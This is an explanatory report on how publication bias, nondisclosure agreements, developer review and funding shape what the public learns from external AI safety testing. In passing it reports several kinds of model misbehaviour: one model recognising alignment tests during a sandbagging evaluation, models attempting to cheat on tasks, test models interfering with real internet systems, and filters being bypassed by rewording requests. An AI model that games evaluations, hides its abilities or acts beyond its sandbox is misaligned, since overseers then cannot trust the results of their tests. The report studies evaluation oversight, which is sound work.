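# Publication bias and repeat-access incentives in external AI evaluation

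## Who tests AI models from outside, and how findings reach the public

External AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or the review of safety claims about it, by an organisation outside the company that built it (the developer). The developer also runs its own tests and publishes many of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks and how they were tested. An external evaluator can check the developer's claims and may find dangers that the developer missed. Until release, however, only the developer can give anyone access to the model, so outside testing requires its agreement. Each agreed piece of testing or review, called an engagement, has terms that affect what the public later learns.

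### The evaluators and what they need

Some of the best-known evaluators began as nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It started under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was converting into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a separate arm that builds monitoring products, and it still evaluates developers' models.

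Outside testers include commercial firms as well as government institutes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that it had used the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a cybersecurity firm now named Irregular).

The British institute is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and changed its name in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name and describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. Government testers can use secret threat information that private evaluators never see.

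Academics more often supply the tests. Researchers at UC Berkeley, for example, built a set of cyberattack tasks with OpenAI and other developers.

At UK AISI, the lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks from start to report, and the deepest can take several weeks, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no evaluator of GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. With so little time, an evaluator may have to skip its slowest and most thorough tests.

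Evaluators also ask for versions of the model with fewer safeguards. A model ready for release refuses many dangerous requests, so a test on it may measure the refusals and miss what the model is able to do. A "helpful-only" or "railfree" version answers everything. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, describes an example in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused, but the railfree version found a known but inconvenient method that beat a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts.

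Some findings depend on information that only the developer holds, such as a record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when it understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported a reassuring result without knowing there was reason to doubt it.

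Evaluators also need enough model usage, which developers charge for by the token, a fragment of text. Long tasks consume millions of tokens. According to the same OpenAI playbook, when UK AISI raised the budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. An evaluator that cannot afford enough tokens will tend to underestimate the model's capabilities.

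### Testing without the developer's help

An evaluator can avoid most of these negotiations by waiting until the model is released. METR labels each of its evaluation reports either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen carry the second label. CAISI likewise assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it with open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

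Testing a released model independently gives an evaluator more freedom to publish. OpenAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval for such tests. But the results arrive after the public already has the model, and if the weights are closed, the evaluator works with the safeguards on and without the developer's internal records. Outsiders can't use this route for a model that a developer keeps for its own use, so anything they learn about it depends on terms the developer sets.

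### One engagement from invitation to publication

Corran, a fictional developer, plans to release a model in five weeks. Each stage of its story has a counterpart in real engagements.

Corran first decides whether to invite outside testers. It asks Millrace, a small nonprofit that is also invented, to measure how well the model breaks into computer networks. It asks nobody to examine how its own staff use the model, so no outside finding on that subject will exist. Developers generally have this choice. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that no one was forcing companies to work with outside experts. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats the timing and depth of outside testing as the developer's decision.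 Europe is a partial exception, because companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice commit to outside evaluation unless they can show that a model is comparably safe to others or cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Millrace then signs a contract and a nondisclosure agreement, in which it promises to keep Corran's confidential information secret. Such agreements protect unreleased products, which few companies would share if a rival might soon learn the details. The scope of the agreement depends largely on what counts as confidential. In the sample clauses that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the term covers the evaluator's own work product and even the terms of the agreement.

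Evaluators may also keep an engagement itself secret. METR staff use an animal codename for each unreleased model, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) cautions them against confirming that they lack access to something, because outsiders could then work out by elimination what they do have access to. Corran and Millrace agree on what may be made public later, but Corran has more bargaining power because Millrace cannot get the model anywhere else.

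Millrace has three weeks to test the model. Corran sets the dates and the level of access, and Millrace chooses which tests to run first. Without safeguards, the model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. With safeguards on, rewording requests in a certain way gets past the filters. Millrace also sees hints that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but has no time to pursue them.

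Access can change from one engagement to the next. In August 2026, after models under test at UK AISI and Irregular had interfered with real systems on the internet, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it assesses evaluators' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. UK AISI chooses its experiments and report format before it receives a model, mainly to save time and check quality. This also makes it harder for staff to drop an awkward test afterwards.

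Millrace then writes a private report for Corran. Millrace decides what to include, so a doubtful result may go no further. Corran's engineers reproduce the rewording trick and block it. This makes users safer, but the finding now describes a version that nobody will use, so Corran has a fair argument for leaving it out of anything public.

Some developers write the reports on outside testers' findings themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of what outside testers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce, and wrote the reports. A developer can then leave out a result that worried the tester because its own staff rated it as minor.

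Millrace wants to publish, so it sends its draft to Corran for review. Corran's lawyers strike out a passage on the network attacks because it would reveal how the company monitors its systems. A reader of the final text cannot tell whether the lawyers were protecting a secret or Corran's reputation.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed no conclusions in response to the review, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. An evaluator's conclusions can depend heavily on such information. METR's estimate of the length of task that the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat. METR therefore relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly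 beyond the state of the art.

A developer may also have the right to leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that option in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

If Corran approves the rest, Millrace can publish its own report, as SecureBio did with its full results on GPT-5.6 Sol. Corran can also put a summary in its system card, where the developer controls the wording. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it asks evaluators to confirm the facts in such summaries but has the final say on what the card contains. A line in Corran's card that "external testers found improved cyber capabilities" would be accurate but omit the six successes in ten.

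Sometimes no findings are published, and this need not be the developer's decision. At Apollo Research, every new project starts at the most restrictive level of secrecy, and staff must justify any relaxation. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that some research could do harm in the wrong hands. Governments have their own reasons for not publishing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions completed evaluations of unreleased models, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

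Adverse findings, meaning results that count against a model's safety or a developer's claims, do sometimes reach the public. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research (METR, 2026). METR had seen non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its case. A finding can be lost at any of the stages above, but determining how often that happens requires evidence.

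### Who pays

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses payment for its evaluations and donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its funding comes from gifts by foundations and individuals, with some government money. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR does accept free access and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations.

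Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies that commission its work to pay a fair market price, because it believes a working evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. It does not accept fees that depend on the results, or grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors cash or usage credits, which some decline, and also rules out payment that depends on results. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time.

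A ban on fees tied to results removes the crudest conflict of interest, but the developer still decides who gets the next contract. Refusing all fees goes further, but even an evaluator with ample donations needs access to the unreleased model, which donors cannot provide. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. METR's recent fundraising suggests that the shortage does not affect every evaluator equally. A common fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on any one developer, but on its own it would leave developers in control of access.

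Published reports and system cards contain only what came through these stages. That leaves four questions: which engagements nobody reported, which findings needed the developer's consent to appear, what evaluators held back in the hope of being invited again, and whether the published record misleads the people who rely on it.

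## What publication bias means for a record of tests

Publication bias distorts the public record when a result's chance of publication depends on what the result is. If adverse results are less likely to be published than favourable ones, the record makes AI models look safer than the tests found them to be. If evaluators prefer to publish alarming results, it makes them look more dangerous. The bias can be unintentional. Corran, the fictional developer in the previous section, had a fair reason to leave out a way around its filters that its engineers had already blocked. But favourable results never need fixing, so routinely leaving out fixed problems removes only adverse results.

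Researchers call this the "file drawer problem". Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, credits Robert Rosenthal with coining the term in 1979 for researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. In Rosenthal's worst case, the journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the rest sit unpublished in file drawers.

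### The formula and an example

Suppose developers build 100 models and external evaluators test 50 of them. Fifteen tests give adverse results and 35 give favourable ones. Developers and evaluators then publish 40 per cent of the adverse results and 80 per cent of the favourable ones.

| | Public | Not public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, adverse result | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Tested, favourable result | 28 | 7 | 35 |
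| Not tested | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Six of the 34 published results (18 per cent) are adverse, but the true share is 15 in 50 (30 per cent).

The general formula needs three numbers. Let p be the true share of tests with an adverse result, a the publication rate of adverse results and b the publication rate of favourable results. Then:

Adverse share of published results = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

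The numerator is the share of all tests that were adverse and became public. The denominator is the share of all tests that became public. In the example, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the denominator is 0.12 + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.68, so the fraction is 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18 per cent.

The true odds of an adverse result are 15 to 35, but the published odds are 6 to 28, half as high. Publication multiplies the true odds by a/b, the ratio between the two publication rates, so the bias depends only on that ratio. If both rates were 40 per cent, the record would contain 6 adverse and 14 favourable results, and the adverse share would still be 30 per cent even though most results were missing. If the rates in the example were swapped, 12 of the 26 published results would be adverse, and the record would overstate the danger at 46 per cent.

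A reader can't use the formula to work out the true share of adverse results from the published share without knowing that ratio. The same 34 reports, 18 per cent of them adverse, could come from the example or from a set of tests in which 18 per cent of results were adverse and evaluators published adverse and other results at the same rate.

Knowing the total number of tests helps a reader interpret the published results. A reader who learns that 50 tests took place knows that 16 results are missing. If all 16 were favourable, the 6 published adverse results would be the only ones, and if all 16 were adverse, there would be 22. The true share of adverse results therefore lies between 12 and 44 per cent. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about anyone's motives. Finding the exact figure requires the missing results.

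### Faults that look like publication bias

A record can be small without being biased. If evaluators published a random fifth of the 50 results, the record would contain ten reports, on average three of them adverse. Chance might make it two or four, so the estimate would be rough, but it would not be systematically too high or too low, and more reports would make it more precise. Publication bias does not shrink as reports accumulate. With 10,000 models and the same rates, the record would contain 600 adverse results in 3,400, which is still 18 per cent.

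Poor testing is a separate fault, because p measures what the tests found, not how many models are dangerous. Suppose 20 of the 50 tested models were dangerous and short, cheap tests missed five of them. Publishing every result would still show only 15. Both faults can affect the same record, in which case the 20 dangerous models produce 15 adverse results, of which six are published.

The choice of models to test can also skew the record, a problem statisticians call selection bias. If developers mostly invite evaluators to examine models they expect to do well, the 50 tested models will be safer than the 50 untested ones. Even if every result is published, the whole group will then look safer than it is, because the untested models have no results to publish.

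Selective reporting happens within a published report, as it did in Corran's vague system card line about "improved cyber capabilities". Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, distinguish "study publication bias", in which whether a study is published depends on its results, from "outcome reporting bias", in which researchers choose which outcomes of a published study to report. Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim (2022), in *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, use "reporting bias" for both.

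Selective reporting can make a record more misleading even as more results are published. Suppose that three of the nine unpublished adverse results in the example are published, but in reports worded so that readers take them for favourable. The record grows from 34 reports to 37, but only six are still recognisably adverse, so their share falls from 18 to 16 per cent. Anyone who measures openness by counting reports would record an improvement. To detect the problem, a reader has to compare each report with what the evaluator found.

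### What a reader can infer from silence

Sixty-six of the 100 models have no published result. If outsiders do not know which models evaluators tested, they can only assign each of the 66 the same chance of having an unpublished adverse result, which is 9 in 66, or 14 per cent. If someone then publishes a list of the 50 tested models, without results, readers can rule out the untested models and narrow the 66 down to 16. Nine of those 16 had adverse results, so the chance for each rises to 56 per cent.

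For a test that the reader knows took place, the chance that silence hides an adverse result is:

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

In the example this is 0.18 / 0.32. If the list is secret, the untested models dilute the figure. With t as the share of models tested, the chance becomes:

tp(1 − a) / (1 − t + t[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)])

That gives 0.09 / 0.66. The dilution weakens as testing becomes more common. If evaluators tested 90 of the 100 models and published at the same rates, the chance would be 42 per cent even with no list. The example supplies all these rates, but a real reader would have to estimate them.

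If the untested models resemble the tested ones, 15 of those 50 would also have given an adverse result. Adding the nine hidden adverse results makes 24 problem models among the 66 without a published result, or 36 per cent. So when the list of tests is secret, a reader who sees no result for a model should raise their estimate of the chance that it is a problem model only from 30 to 36 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if they know it was tested. A developer with a bad result therefore has much more to gain from silence if the test is secret.

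### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly as one between sellers and buyers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks whether a seller with no competitors can mislead customers by withholding facts. In his model, the seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost.

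Grossman's example is a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted them. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. A seller with even one apple therefore does better by saying so. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who speaks up makes buyers think worse of those who stay silent, until only the worst seller has no reason to speak.

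Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

By the same reasoning, the 100-model example would turn out differently if the list of tests were public. Readers would treat the seven models with unpublished favourable results as probable failures, so their developers would publish. Readers could then infer that the nine models still without published results had adverse ones. If some of those nine results were milder than others, the developers of the mildest would publish next, so that readers would not mistake their results for the worst. On this theory, publication rates depend on what readers know.

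Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a short summary of a long safety evaluation are in a similar position. They would be wise to assume that the omitted results are less flattering, but they cannot tell by how much.

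### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his own model makes a similar assumption, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He mentions the case in which nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but does not explore it.

Dye (1985) took up a version of that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of his answers is that investors can't distinguish a manager who has no forecast from one who is hiding a bad one. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) explain in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that managers then disclose values above a cut-off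 and withhold those below it. Investors mark the company down when they hear nothing, but not to the lowest possible value, because the manager may have nothing to report.

Suppose that Grossman's box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, that only half of all sellers have counted, and that a seller who has not counted cannot prove it. By Dye's reasoning, sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 apples then stay silent. The boxes of silent sellers are a mixture of uncounted ones, which contain 50 apples on average, and counted ones below this 41-apple cut-off, which contain about 21. Together they average 41, so a buyer will pay for 41 apples, and a seller who has counted 30 gains by staying silent. If nine sellers in ten have counted, the cut-off falls to 24. It reaches zero, and Grossman's result holds, only when buyers know that every seller has counted.

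The same is true in the 100-model example. Suppose every developer acts purely in its own interest, so that all 35 favourable results are published and all 15 adverse ones are withheld. If the list of tests is public, readers can identify every adverse result because the tested model has no published result. With a secret list, readers cannot distinguish those 15 models from the 50 untested ones. A reader who assumes that the untested models are adverse at the usual rate should put the risk for any model without a published result at 30 in 65, or 46 per cent. That is worse than average but far from certain, so developers with adverse results have no reason to publish them.

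External AI testing often meets Dye's condition, because the codenames and nondisclosure agreements that protect unreleased models also keep outsiders from knowing whether a developer invited no testers or withheld a bad report.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, note that later events sometimes reveal that managers were withholding information. This happens when investors learn bad news from another source and the managers then release figures showing that the situation is less serious than investors feared.

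Outsiders may know that a test took place but not how much it found. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a hedge fund that shows investors its early trading record but chooses the record's start date. However long the record is, the investors can't rule out earlier losses. Similarly, readers of a system card that reports ten outside tests can't rule out an unreported eleventh.

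Disclosure can also be costly, for example because it helps competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats costs and missing evidence as one problem. In its model, each sender has a disclosure cost that outsiders cannot see, and Dye's case is the one in which that cost is either zero or infinite. Such costs could explain why some favourable AI results stay private, since a good result may contain product secrets or details useful to an attacker. They could also explain why some bad news is published. In a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises, which older models without random costs would rule out. A few published adverse findings are therefore weak evidence that nobody is withholding others.

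The same paper shows that a cost of disclosure does not always lead to withholding, contrary to a common belief. If extremely bad outcomes are frequent enough, readers find silence so alarming that senders with moderately bad news will disclose it despite the cost. Whether AI evaluations resemble that case depends on how bad readers think the hidden results could be.

All of this assumes sceptical readers. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists naive readers among the known obstacles to unravelling. A reader who doesn't ask what is missing will take the 18 per cent in the example at face value, and a developer loses nothing with that reader by not disclosing. The disclosure models also assume that a single sender decides what to reveal, whereas publishing a finding about an AI model may require both the evaluator's willingness to write it down and the developer's consent.

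Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigation shows that he withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less often, because buyers expect compensation if they have overpaid and so offer more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. The result depends on the money going to the buyers, since a fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

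### How a denominator made the bias measurable in medicine

Medical researchers can measure publication bias because some regulators hold results that journals do not publish. In the United States, drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to market a drug. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the results with the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse for themselves.

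In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared those files with journal articles. Erick Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, and Rosenthal, who named the file drawer problem, was a co-author. The team looked for an article matching each of 74 registered trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. When database searches and enquiries to the company failed, they sent the company a certified letter asking whether the results had been published.

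| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, they left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and reported only three as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found 48 trials presented as positive, or 94 per cent. By the FDA's analysis, 38 of the 74 trials were positive, or 51 per cent.

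The formula separates the effect of missing trials from the effect of selective reporting within published articles. Of the 74 trials, 36 (49 per cent) were not positive. Journals published 14 of those 36 in some form, and 37 of the 38 positive trials. If the articles had reported all 14 accurately, 14 of the 51 published trials (27 per cent) would have appeared as not positive. Only three (6 per cent) did. Missing trials therefore account for the fall from 49 to 27 per cent, and selective reporting accounts for the fall from 27 to 6 per cent.

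Only the registered plans made that second step visible. In each of the 11 recast trials, the drug showed no significant benefit on the outcome the company had named in advance. Nine articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to a positive result on a different one. Each article on its own would have looked like an ordinary report of a successful trial.

The bias exaggerated the drugs' benefit. On a standard scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, their average effect was 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues still found that each of the 12 drugs beat a placebo. The median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished one had 146, so trial size does not explain which trials went unpublished.

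The study covers only one class of drug and measures only whether the drugs work, not whether they cause harm. It also left out articles that combined several trials, so it probably counted some published trials as unpublished. But the pattern extends well beyond depression. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions.

Because the FDA kept its files, researchers could later check whether reporting had improved. The 2022 study by Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent), compared with 11 per cent of negative trials for the older drugs, on a slightly revised count. Six of the other eight negative trials were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that highlighted a positive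 result. In the intervening years, medical journals and then US law had begun to require public registration of trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

Without such files, researchers have to look for statistical signs of bias in the published results alone. Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that many statistical tests for this existed, but that none was known to detect or rule out the bias reliably. Even the FDA's files did not show whether companies had never submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Similarly, a complete list of AI tests and their results could reveal a shortage of published adverse findings, but not whether the developer had refused consent or the evaluator had chosen not to publish them.

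## Engagements that were never reported

The antidepressant researchers started with 74 registered trials and looked for the ones that journals had left out. AI testing has no register to start from. Outsiders have to assemble a list from system cards, evaluators' websites and government notices, and an engagement can be missing from these in four ways:

- The developer and the evaluator announce nothing.
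- The developer mentions outside testing but not who did it.
- A named evaluator takes part, but nobody publishes a result.
- A government does the testing and keeps the result secret.

When an evaluation's results go unpublished, people can still ask the evaluator and the developer what happened, but only if they know that the evaluator tested the model.

### Tests that nobody announces

Outsiders can document an unannounced test only after somebody reveals it. METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude nearly remained secret. METR has since explained that it did this work entirely under nondisclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the decision to release the models, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It therefore asks people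 not to say that it "audited" either model.

The public heard about the work through a report on "GPT-4 and Claude", which METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates to 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. METR had no right to disclose its findings, so the companies must have agreed to whatever appeared. If they had refused, METR would have had to keep even an alarming result to itself.

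This case shows that a developer and an evaluator could agree to terms that allowed a test to go entirely unreported, but not how often that happened. Reported tests are also a poor guide to unreported ones, because a company has more reason to permit disclosure when the findings are reassuring.

Evaluators sometimes reveal older work because they need it for comparison. In a 2026 study of how well open-weight models can hack, UK AISI cites results from its own internal testing in 2025. Until an evaluator discloses such work, outsiders cannot tell a secretly tested model from an untested one.

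### Testers without names

Google DeepMind and xAI have both referred to outside testing of their models without naming the testers. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5, for example, summarizes testing by unnamed independent groups. The groups wrote their reports independently of Google DeepMind, whose staff then rated the severity of the findings.

The public can infer from a statement like this that someone outside the company had some access to the model, but not how many testers there were, whether they knew the subject or whether they had financial ties to the developer. Journalists can't ask anonymous testers whether the developer's summary is fair. Because METR published under its own name, it could tell readers that OpenAI had the power to block some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. An anonymous tester has no comparable way to warn readers, and has less public reputation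 to lose if the work is careless.

Testers can have good reasons to stay anonymous. People who test whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon may not want to advertise their expertise, and a commercial firm may prefer not to reveal its clients. These reasons apply whether the results are good or bad, so a missing name is weak evidence of what the tester found.

### Named testers with no published result

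Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 names Apollo Research as an outside tester but contains no formal assessment by Apollo. According to the card, Apollo had early access to the model and found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It decided not to give a formal assessment because these would have taken a long time to develop. The card says the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

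Without that explanation, readers might have suspected that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. The explanation is useful because readers learn from it that Apollo made the decision and that its usual tests no longer revealed much about this model, though it leaves open whether the model is safe. It comes from Anthropic's own document, so readers depend on Anthropic for Apollo's reasons.

METR's relationships with Amazon and xAI are harder to interpret. Its list of recent model reports has 15 entries. Three cover Chinese models that METR tested without their developers' involvement. The other 12 are labelled "Partnership", and all of them cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet METR also says it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Google and Meta took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which gives a public account of that work. The list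 includes no similar account of the work with Amazon.

Amazon's own publications fill part of the gap. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company will handle severe risks, thanks METR for feedback during drafting. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) says that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release with its existing safeguards. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) contains almost the same sentence about a later model.

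Outsiders reviewed Amazon's models, and Amazon published their overall verdict. METR's pilot with the company may be missing from METR's list of reports because it examined Amazon's procedures rather than a model, or because it produced too little for a report. The list may also be incomplete, since METR describes the reports on it as recent. Amazon could also have blocked an adverse report, but no public evidence suggests that it did.

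METR's statement about xAI is weaker still. METR says xAI has provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company can provide free model usage without METR ever agreeing to assess one of its models, so the statement does not show that an engagement was suppressed. METR does not list xAI among its past partners. It did publish an estimate in 2025 of how long a task xAI's Grok 4 could complete, although the list of reports has no entry for it.

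### Results that a government keeps

The US government holds the largest known body of unpublished tests. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI, its AI testing centre, had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies could take part. NIST did not list the models or the results.

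By comparison, NIST's website shows at least seven reports on particular models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published the first two jointly with its British counterpart.

| Date | Models assessed | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
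| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI, China |

Five of these reports were public when NIST gave its total of more than 40 evaluations. If the total includes all five, fewer than one evaluation in eight had been made public. However, NIST presented the total as work under agreements with developers. CAISI could test the Chinese models without an agreement because their developers had released the weights, so the total may not include those reports. In that case, only the two joint tests from 2024 would count, or less than 5 per cent of the total.

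The published share could also be larger if CAISI counts each model as a separate evaluation. Its September 2025 report alone would then account for seven, because CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) through 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. Some of CAISI's other findings may also have appeared in developers' system cards. NIST's figure therefore shows that a large amount of testing took place without a full public report, but outsiders cannot tell exactly how much.

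### Why the published reports are mostly about Chinese models

Since the institute became CAISI in June 2025, every report in the table has been about a Chinese model. NIST has also posted a notice about CAISI's work with leading American developers, but American models otherwise appear mainly as a basis for comparison. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

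*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with stronger models that its written results do not name. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Four closed-weight models had completed it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. Readers therefore cannot tell which models on the market are more dangerous than Kimi K3 when used for hacking, at least without their safeguards.

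This pattern has ordinary explanations. No contract with a developer restricts what CAISI can say about a model that anyone can download. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration also told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. But CAISI's tasks include promoting American AI, which also gives it a motive to publicise the faults of foreign models. The reports in the table would look much the same under either explanation.

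CAISI's reports on Chinese models mix criticism with praise. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but also that it might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Without equally detailed reports on American models, readers cannot tell whether CAISI finds as much to criticise in those.

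### The reported order to stop publishing

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's three new agreements within a week of the May announcement. The link to the page first led to a message that the page could not be found, and later to CAISI's general website.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Even the company that built a model might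 therefore not know about a finding, which is not possible when the only restriction is the developer's own contract.

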